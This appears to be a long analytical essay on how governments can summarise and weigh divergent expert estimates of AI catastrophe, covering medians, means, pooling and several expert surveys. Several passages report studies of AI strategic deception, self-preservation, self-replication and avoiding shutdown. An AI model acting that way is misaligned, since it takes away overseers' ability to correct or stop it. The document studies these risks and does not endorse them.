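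They also quoted some estimates, including a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 from a study with 80 participants, evidently the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. That figure matches the median for the tournament's AI experts, but they left out the superforecasters' 0.73%. They listed the risk from AI as "increasing" in one table, but wrote on the same page that the uncertainties made any change difficult to determine.

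Willis and colleagues judged response and recovery "not applicable" to AI because the possible routes to disaster were too unclear. But RAND advised the British government on loss-of-control incidents the following year, so evidently planning could begin without a full list of routes.

### Scenarios without weights

Willis and colleagues recommend testing strategies against many plausible scenarios and choosing strategies that work in most of them. The unweighted scenarios from the British government and the OECD suit this purpose. *Dark Speculation* (2025) gives another reason to use scenarios: AI may cause events that nobody has yet imagined. Forecasters cannot give a probability to an event until someone has described it.

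Scenarios work best when one policy does well in all of them. They are harder to use when different policies do best in different scenarios, as in this invented example, with total costs in billions of pounds.

| Policy | No serious AI incident | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Monitor and prepare | 1 | 51 |
| Restrict development | 21 | 31 |

Officials can choose a policy without probabilities. One who plans for the worst case would restrict development, because that policy has the lowest maximum cost, 31. Another might want to minimise the maximum regret, where regret is the difference between what a policy costs and what the best policy would have cost in the same scenario. That official would monitor and prepare, which has a maximum regret of 20, compared with 21 for restriction and 69 for doing nothing.

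An official who wants to minimize expected cost needs a probability, but only a rough one. For example, doing nothing might minimize expected cost if the chance of an incident is below 2%, monitoring if it is between 2% and 50%, and restriction if it is above 50%. Experts who put the chance at 3% and 40% would then recommend the same policy, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 13.

Rules that avoid probabilities still require judging how much weight to give the bad scenario. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* starts from the fact that nobody can know how AI will develop, but assuming the worst means giving the bad scenario full weight however unlikely it is. Readers who get no weights will probably supply their own. Hickman argues that everyone already has an implicit model of where the world is heading. If she is right, one minister will dismiss a scenario that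 another takes seriously without either having to explain why.

### Advice that spells out its assumptions

Andy Stirling, who has studied and taken part in scientific advice to governments, proposes a different substitute in *Keep it complex* (2010). He wants advice to be "plural and conditional", meaning that advisers would set out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence and explain which assumptions and values each depends on.

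Advisers might write that loss of control of AI looks like a remote possibility if monitoring continues to catch dangerous behaviour, but much more likely if AI systems learn to hide it. Such advice can include probabilities, as long as each is stated with its assumptions.

Stirling's best evidence against single answers comes from 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave narrow uncertainty ranges or none, but results across the studies differed by orders of magnitude. Together they could support almost any ranking of the technologies, so a minister who saw only one study would have been badly misled.

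His evidence that plural advice works in practice is weaker. He and his colleagues mapped how leading science advisers' views on genetically modified crops depended on the way they framed the options. Civil servants told him that the results would be "absolutely no use" to policymakers, but the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, liked having the alternatives laid out. This is only one minister's reaction, reported by an inventor of the exercise. He also cites the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which publishes its members' differing recommendations and their reasons. The committee is a good model for recording disagreement, but its members can soon compare their expectations with new economic data, while advisers on AI catastrophe may never be able to check theirs.

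Officials can also pick whichever assumption suits them. Stirling accepts that plural advice is open to political pressure, but argues that it makes the pressure more visible than a single verdict does.

### When a "non-trivial" chance is enough

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) sets a lower bar for taking loss of control seriously. The team reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. Three of the team rated whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole property and would generalise beyond the test. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible".

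This phrase grades the evidence and is not a probability. Uuk and colleagues stress that it doesn't mean the risk is unlikely, although an official could easily read it that way. They argue that, whether or not catastrophic loss of control is likely, the uncertainty is "sufficiently non-trivial to warrant sustained analytical attention". They recommend continued monitoring, more research on testing AI systems and understanding their inner workings, and treating loss of control separately from deliberate misuse.

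The paper's evidence is enough to justify these steps, which are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, but it would not justify a pause in AI development. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter calling for a pause, but the paper doesn't ask for one.) "Non-trivial" also implies some minimum probability, since a one-in-a-billion chance would presumably not qualify, and the paper doesn't specify what that minimum is.

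The grades also depend on who assigns them. Stricter scoring would make six of the eight properties only "speculative", and more generous scoring would make two "highly plausible". The studies cover AI systems up to mid-2025, so they predate the breach of Hugging Face.

### Decisions with and without a figure

Officials can decide on cheap, reversible measures without a probability if those measures would be useful across most of the range of estimates. Examples include testing AI systems, collecting incident reports, writing contingency plans and funding research. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a January meeting at which experts and two members of Congress discussed such "no-regrets" actions, including some for loss of control. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also favours investments that are useful across scenarios, and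 warns that experts may keep disagreeing until events resolve the question.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept such policies if they help even when the risk is negligible. The reader who asked about uncertainty sensibly added that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

Officials can sometimes compare measures without agreeing on the size of the risk. If two measures cost the same, one that halves the risk is better than one that cuts it by a tenth, whatever the starting level. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 American experts about measures like these in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026). The experts' answers could help a government decide where to start, but not how much to spend.

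However, officials cannot defend a pause, a ban on open releases or a large shift of money from pandemics to AI without some judgement of the size of the risk. These measures have major downsides and could be a serious mistake if the risk is tiny. The judgement can be a range, as long as it is precise enough to settle the choice. In the invented example, an official who was confident that the risk was above 50% would not need to know whether it was 60% or 90%.

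Even an accurate overall probability would not be enough for these decisions. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk. For an asteroid, they can compare the risk with and without an attempt to deflect it. For AI, the baseline is much harder to define, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of building a good product. An official considering a pause needs separate estimates of the risk with and without it, neither of which is provided by a single probability of doom.

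## Medians, averages and full distributions

Officials who decide they need a rough probability will usually have several experts' estimates, and how they summarise these can determine what they decide. For example, suppose there are two hypothetical panels of ten experts, all estimating the probability of the same AI catastrophe by the same date.

- Panel A answers 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 3%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%.
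- Panel B answers 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 3%, 3%, 3%, 4%, 4% and 5%.

Both panels have a median of 3%, so they would look identical in a briefing that gave only the median. But panel A's highest estimate is 500 times its lowest, while panel B's is 2.5 times its lowest.

### Three ways to reach a single number

The median is the middle of the ranked answers, so with ten experts it lies halfway between the fifth and the sixth. If the highest answer rose from 50% to 99%, the median would not change. This protects the summary from one careless answer, but it also means that the median does not reflect how worried the most worried experts are.

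Forecasters also call the mean the linear pool. For n experts who give probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The average estimate is 11.8% for panel A and 3.2% for panel B. Panel A's estimates add up to 117.7 percentage points, and 110 of those come from four people.

The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to differences between small probabilities. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), and 20% has odds of 0.25. The analyst multiplies all the experts' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

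O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then probability = O / (1 + O)

Panel A's figure is 2.9% and panel B's is 3.1%. By this measure, panel A looks slightly less worried than panel B, even though four experts in panel A answered 10% or more and nobody in panel B went above 5%.

Changing one answer in panel A shows what each summary responds to.

| Change to panel A | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
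|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| One expert moves from 50% to 90% | 3% | 15.8% | 3.6% |
| One expert moves from 0.1% to 0.001% | 3% | 11.8% | 1.9% |
| One expert moves from 0.1% to zero | 3% | 11.8% | 0% |

The geometric mean of odds is attractive in theory because it gives weight to differences between very small probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends it only if extreme answers should be taken literally. An expert who writes 0.001% instead of 0.1% may have a good reason for the lower figure, or may have added the two zeros without much thought.

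Answers of exactly zero are a bigger problem, because a single one makes the geometric mean of odds zero. Several superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave that answer for extinction from AI. An analyst can replace zeros with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on the number chosen. Adamczewski tried this on researchers' forecasts of when AI will match people at all work. He had to treat every probability below about 10% as 10%, and every one above about 90% as 90%, before the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the ordinary mean. This illustrates how little the ordinary mean changes when a forecast is 0.01% instead of 1%.

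### A safeguard that is worth buying above 6%

Suppose a safeguard costs C, the catastrophe would cost L, and the safeguard removes a share r of the risk. Without it, the expected loss is pL. With it, the government pays C and still faces an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. The safeguard is worth its cost when C is less than rpL, or in other words when

p > C / (rL)

If the safeguard costs £3 billion and halves the risk of a catastrophe that would cost £100 billion, the threshold is 3 / (0.5 × 100), or 6%.

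| Summary of panel A | Value | Expected saving | Worth £3 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3% | £1.5 billion | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% | £1.5 billion | No |
| Mean | 11.8% | £5.9 billion | Yes |
| Experts above 6% | 4 of 10 | | Four yes, six no |

For panel B, all three averages are below 6% and so is every expert, so the choice of summary doesn't matter.

If the official thinks each member of panel A is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct summary for this decision. The expected saving is proportional to the probability, so averaging the savings calculated from the ten experts' estimates gives the same answer as using the mean estimate. The median works like a vote, with six experts against the safeguard and four for it, so it doesn't reflect how much each side thinks is at stake. The six opponents think buying the safeguard would waste at most £3 billion,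 while the expert at 50% thinks not buying it would waste £22 billion.

However, the mean justifies the safeguard only because of two experts. Without the expert at 50%, it falls to 7.5%, which is still high enough. Without the expert at 30% as well, it falls to 4.7%, which isn't. A minister about to spend £3 billion should know this, and "four of ten experts put the risk above the break-even point" is a better warning of it than any average.

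Officials usually face more than one decision. A safeguard that halved the same risk for £25 million would be worth buying if the risk were above 0.05%, and all twenty experts would support it. At a cost of £30 billion, the threshold would be 60% and none of them would. Officials can check any threshold against the full distribution, whereas a single number only suits the decision its author had in mind. The geometric mean of odds is the least useful of the three here because it gives the answers' typical order of magnitude but corresponds to neither an expected cost nor a vote.

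### For and against combining experts

There is a simple mathematical reason why pooled estimates often beat individuals. Forecasters commonly score a probability by its squared distance from the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On this score,

error of the mean = average error of the experts − variance of their answers

If no catastrophe happens, panel A's experts have an average error of 0.039, and the mean of their forecasts has an error of 0.014. The difference of 0.025 is the variance of their forecasts, and it is the same if the catastrophe happens. An official who relies on the mean can therefore expect a better score than one who picks an expert at random. With panel B the gain is less than 0.0001, because its experts hardly disagree.

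A pooled forecast can still be inaccurate. One expert may do better than the pool, and errors that everyone shares do not cancel out, which is why both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress even after pooling. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a case where pooling did work, with a mostly accurate median forecast for tests related to AI research and development. Three-quarters of those forecasters also gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, but their success on one-year benchmarks is little evidence of whether they are right about that risk.

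The main objection to pooling is that it averages the judgements of experts who hold different models of the world. David Keith argued this in a 1996 essay on combining expert judgements, as did Granger Morgan in a 2014 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. One expert may expect AI to remain an ordinary tool, while another expects autonomous systems that resist being switched off. Their average describes a world that neither expects. Counting how many experts hold each view does not solve the problem, because the share who hold a view is not the probability that it is correct, and the organisers influence that share when they choose whom to invite.

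Panel A shows how this can lead to a bad decision. Suppose its four most worried experts expect AI systems that could evade the safeguard, so they think it would remove only a tenth of the risk. The other six still think it would remove half. An analyst who averages each input separately gets a risk of 11.8% and an effectiveness of 34%, which implies a saving of £4 billion, so the safeguard seems worth its £3 billion cost. But if each expert's saving is calculated from their own two numbers, the average is only £1.5 billion. The analyst's figure is higher because it 'applies the other six experts' confidence in the safeguard to the four worried experts' high risk estimates. Just one of the ten, the expert at 50%, thinks the safeguard would save more than it costs.

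Pooling estimates makes most sense when experts share a general view of the subject and differ because of noise, particularly if the question will resolve soon enough for someone to check the pooled estimate. Forecasts of test scores often meet these conditions, but estimates of catastrophe mostly do not, because experts disagree about what AI systems will be like and whether people will be able to control them.

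Officials can find out whether the disagreement affects a decision by working through that decision separately with each expert's complete view. If every view leads to the same choice, they do not need an average. Otherwise, an average would hide the disagreement that the minister has to judge. A minister who minimises expected loss and trusts all the experts equally will still, in effect, average their conclusions when making the final choice. That is defensible as long as the averaging comes last and the briefing shows what went into it.

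### What AI researchers answered in 2023

The best-known distribution of experts' answers comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the shares below. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the exact questions and the median and mean answers. Each respondent got one of three versions, chosen at random, of a question about extinction or comparable disempowerment.

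| Cause in the question | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. For the version in the first row, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points.

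The medians in the first two rows are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Yet its median was twice as high, and the same was true in 2022. Respondents may have given the specific cause a higher probability because it is easier to imagine.

The medians also exaggerate the effect of the wording. People like round numbers, so few answers are likely to fall between 5% and 10%. The median then stays at 5% until half the respondents give at least 10%, when it jumps to 10%. Here the share rose by only four points, from 47% to 51%, and the headline figure doubled. (The paper describes these shares both as "at least 10%" and as "greater than 10%", but only "at least" fits a median of exactly 10%.)

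A minister who tracked only the median would have missed a change in opinion elsewhere in the survey. Grace and colleagues asked all respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least 10% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, only 38% did, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016.

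The same question shows another weakness of medians, which is that they need not add up.

| Long-run outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |
| Bad overall | 18% | 15% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Good overall | 29% | 25% |
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 75% |

The medians add up to about 75%, so a pie chart of them would have a gap. The means add up to 100% because each respondent's answers did.

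The format of this question may also have lowered the answers. Assuming that such powerful machines exist should raise the risk, but the mean of 9% is well below the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general. Perhaps people assign a lower probability to disaster when they also have to assign probabilities to four other outcomes.

The mean can mislead badly when answers have no upper limit. The survey asked some researchers how many years it would take before full automation of all jobs had a 50% chance of being feasible. Adamczewski reports a median answer of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000 years. The mean was so high because the analysts had entered "never" as 100 million years.

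Wording affected the answers about timing even more than those about extinction. The survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the results. Of the seven that reported either date, six gave only the earlier one and one gave both. He therefore wants the survey to have one combined headline forecast, so that readers cannot pick the date they like. Keith's and Morgan's objection is weaker here because respondents were assigned a wording at random, so different models of the world cannot explain the gap.

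### The researchers who did not answer

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took the survey. Among those who did, 38% gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of 10% or more. If all the other researchers had given it less than 10%, the share among everyone contacted would be about 6%. If they had all given it 10% or more, the share would be about 91%. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about the direction of any bias from the response rate alone, and have to look at who did not respond and why.

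Grace and colleagues offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They looked up public information on 589 people who had not responded. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, but seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes.

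The 5% median does not seem to result from worried researchers being more likely to take part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have joined because of an interest in the subject.

The number of sceptics who refused is harder to measure. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts replies that half the respondents saw questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before any mention of extinction. In 2024 it asked people who had declined to take part for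 their reasons, and two of the twelve who answered cited effects they expected such research to have, for example support for slowing AI down.

Twelve people are too few to settle the question, but a rough calculation shows how much refusals could change the result. If researchers who put the extremely bad outcome below 10% had been half as likely to respond as the rest, the true share who put it at 10% or more would be about 23%, which is much lower than 38% but still nearly a quarter of the field.

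A respondent who writes 5% might also mean something far smaller, as may have been true of the college graduates who switched from percentages to odds in the tournament's follow-up. AI Impacts doubts this, reasoning that someone who believes the probability is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%. Many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, which would hardly affect the median or the mean but could change the geometric mean of odds enormously.

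Surveys that ask people to choose from ranges lose information too. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median answer from the Harvard audience was "40–60%", so the median respondent's estimate could have been 41% or 59%.

### Later surveys, and what their numbers measure

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of the AI Impacts respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions, and support for a slowdown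 is not an estimate of risk.

Governments have also received survey results as the share of experts who gave each answer. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's advisory body on AI, included a survey in this form on how concerned experts were about various risks. This format keeps the disagreement visible, and experts do not have to invent a probability. But "concerned" can mean that a harm is likely, that it would be terrible, or both. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in their question about concern, in which 86% of respondents called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern.

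According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel began in June 2025 and completed three rounds of questions, with experts spending a median of 44 minutes on each round. The institute asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would choose each of several descriptions of AI progress in 2030, but initially reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute changed its report after criticism. The corrected version states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say that rapid progress best matches events.

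Expecting 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. Two experts could also both write down 23% for different reasons. One could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and 77% a slower one, and would then think it almost impossible for most of the panel to choose the rapid one. The other might see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that no one will.

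### Showing the whole distribution

If the panel is small, a writer can print one dot for each expert. Each band below spans a factor of ten, and one boundary is at the 6% threshold for the safeguard.

| Estimate | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% to 0.6% | ●●● | |
| 0.6% to 6% | ●●● | ●●●●●●●●●● |
| 6% to 60% | ●●●● | |

A minister can see at once that the members of panel B agree with each other, that those of panel A don't, and that four members of panel A gave answers above the threshold. With hundreds of experts, a histogram (a bar chart of how many answers fall in each band) shows the same things.

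The bands above follow a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. Small probabilities need this kind of scale. If the bands were each ten percentage points wide, six members of panel A would share the lowest one, and readers could not tell 0.1% from 3%. But a logarithmic scale has no place for zero, so the writer must count answers of zero separately. It also gives the step from 0.1% to 1% the same width as the step from 5% to 50%, although the larger step adds fifty times as much to the expected loss. A writer whose readers are weighing costs should print the percentages or the expected losses next to the chart.

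Percentiles fit in a sentence when there is no room for a chart. For panel A, a writer could say "the middle estimate was 3%, and the middle half ran from 0.5% to 20%". For panel B, the middle half runs from 3% to 4%. Adamczewski suggests similar wording for the researchers' forecasts of full automation. The median expert gave it a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048, a quarter gave less than 1%, and another quarter gave more than 60%. He chose the middle half because a band containing 95% of the forecasts would have covered almost the whole chart.

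Percentiles can still hide a split. When Adamczewski plotted the forecasts for the automation of all occupations by 2080 and by 2100, he found one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The median can then fall in a gap between clusters, where there are almost no forecasts. A reader given only "middle half" figures might imagine a smooth spread of opinion, while a histogram would show both clusters.

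None of these displays shows how one person's answers fit together. Grace and colleagues drew a chart with a thin vertical bar for each of 800 respondents, divided into the person's probabilities for the five long-run outcomes and sorted from most to least optimistic. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. An official who divided these researchers into optimists and pessimists would miss how many of them take both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously.

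## Named camps and the reasons behind them

A chart of experts' estimates leaves out their reasons. Two experts may both answer 3%, one because she thinks AI will probably never be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, the other because he thinks people will probably keep very powerful systems under control. If AI suddenly became much more capable, the first would have to raise her estimate, while the second might not change his.

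An assessment can group experts into camps by their reasons. The writer gives each camp a neutral name, states its conclusion in words its members would accept, and describes the evidence that would change their minds.

### Why names and professions are poor substitutes

Sorting experts by name, into a "Hinton camp" and a "LeCun camp", tells an official very little, even if it is easier. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Hinton's estimate at about 50% and *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts it at 10–20%, but an official cannot learn his reasoning from either figure.

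Professions are easier to count, but people in the same profession don't all reason alike. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and got 111 responses, mostly from academics. He took common objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts, turned them into nine statements and asked respondents to rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for five of the statements.

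| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
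| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differ clearly from everyone else on whether people can always turn AI off, but only slightly on whether AI will try to preserve itself. It would therefore be wrong to tell a minister that safety researchers expect AI to protect itself and engineers don't. The paper's percentages and averages also imply that the group included only seven or eight safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship that funded the study.

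### "Controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent"

Field also looked for camps based on beliefs. He found that people who expect AI systems to be tools without goals also tend to think that humans can switch them off and that the risks are overstated, which he called the "AI as controllable tool" view. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expect self-preservation drives to emerge and want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

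The evidence for two separate groups is weaker than these names suggest. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Such correlations could come from a continuous range of opinion as easily as from two clusters of people, and the paper gives no count of how many people hold either view.

The camps also overlap a lot. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. However, *The Economics of p(doom)* describes Field's findings as "two polarized camps".

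"Uncontrollable" is also a poor name, because someone who works on controlling AI presumably thinks control might be possible. "Expects advanced AI to develop its own goals" would be closer to what the group believes.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of his respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. When Field gave his respondents short articles on AI, their views barely changed.

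### Eleven "skeptics" and eleven "concerned"

The Forecasting Research Institute tested much more thoroughly whether reading and argument would bring the two sides together. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 22 people, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

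The 11 "skeptics" had taken part in the institute's 2022 tournament, where they put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the 11 "concerned" participants, the organisers looked for people likely to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Several of the concerned also had strong forecasting records, so the groups were not clearly divided by forecasting skill.

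The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world's population stayed below 1 million or its yearly output stayed below $1 trillion.

Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

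| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| The same, range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
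| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the concerned and the skeptics narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because six of the concerned lowered their estimates. Three of those six said they did so because of the policy response to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of the skeptics' arguments.

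Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the rest. In a survey at the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well. Skeptics thought that many things would have to go wrong before 2100, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned pointed to rapid progress, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the right goals, and commercial pressure to be careless. The result also suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the main reason for the skeptics' views, at least among people willing to spend 80 hours on the subject.

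Adversarial collaborations in other fields often have unclear results too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave more complicated answers.

### How little the cruxes explained

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. For each crux, they estimated how likely the event was and how high they would consider the risk if the event happened.

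One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make skeptics worry more, because they wanted evidence from the real world. If several years passed without one, the concerned would worry less. But for the median pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%.

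Part of the reason is arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is:

current risk = P(event) × risk if it happens + P(no event) × risk if it doesn't

Suppose someone at 25% sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. Their estimate must then rise to 29.7% if the event doesn't happen, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. Similarly, a skeptic at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%, since anything more would already put the current estimate above 0.1%. An unlikely event could still change a skeptic's mind dramatically. An official looking for warning signs should therefore ask about these events as well as the cruxes that score best on average.

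The 5% figure applies to one crux at a time. The organisers did not ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, and they calculated the estimates for the case where an event does not happen instead of asking for them. They also noticed that people may read the same question and imagine different events. If the question is about an AI system that resists being shut down, a concerned participant may picture one that defies a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture a harmless case that only technically counts. A briefing that says what would change a camp's mind can avoid this problem by defining the event tightly.

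The most useful cruxes for the concerned group were mainly about alignment research, while those for the skeptics were mainly about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. A government that funds research on only one group's cruxes may do little to persuade the other.

The summer 2026 breach of Hugging Face is closer to the evidence skeptics wanted than anything available in 2023. A new round of forecasts from the same 22 people would show whether the breach changed their views.

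### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups gave much closer estimates, 30% and 40%, when the organisers asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. This question covered a longer period and more outcomes: extinction, a halving of the population, or human well-being falling below 4 out of 10. Some of the agreement may therefore come from counting disasters that people survive, but the project doesn't show how much.

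The other answers suggest that the groups disagree less about whether AI will become powerful than about how quickly people will lose their dominance once it does. Both groups were almost certain that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this to happen more than 400 years later.

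The Forecasting Research Institute traces some of this disagreement to more general views of the world. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as many large mammals did after humans spread. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps.

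These reasons would make better camp names than "skeptic" and "concerned". Several skeptics objected that they were concerned too. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. A minister who heard only that 11 forecasters were "skeptics" would probably assume they saw no need to act.

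### Comparing people who never met

Bringing opponents together takes months. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) instead used AI to analyse arguments that people had already made in public. The arguments came from long interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026, many of them with AI researchers and executives.

Three language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared almost every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, over 9,000 pairs, and looked for root disagreements, which do not depend on another disagreement between the same two people.

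| Type of claim | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AI systems will contain bad ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | Countermeasures have followed past breakthroughs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Most of the disagreement is about how AI will develop and what it will cause, which fits the Forecasting Research Institute's results. The rest is about definitions.

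This approach is most useful for comparing individuals. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, are at opposite ends of any list of p(doom) figures. Koçak and colleagues found that both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree mainly about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that leaves no second chance. An official can ask other experts about each of these points, which a pair of percentages would not show.

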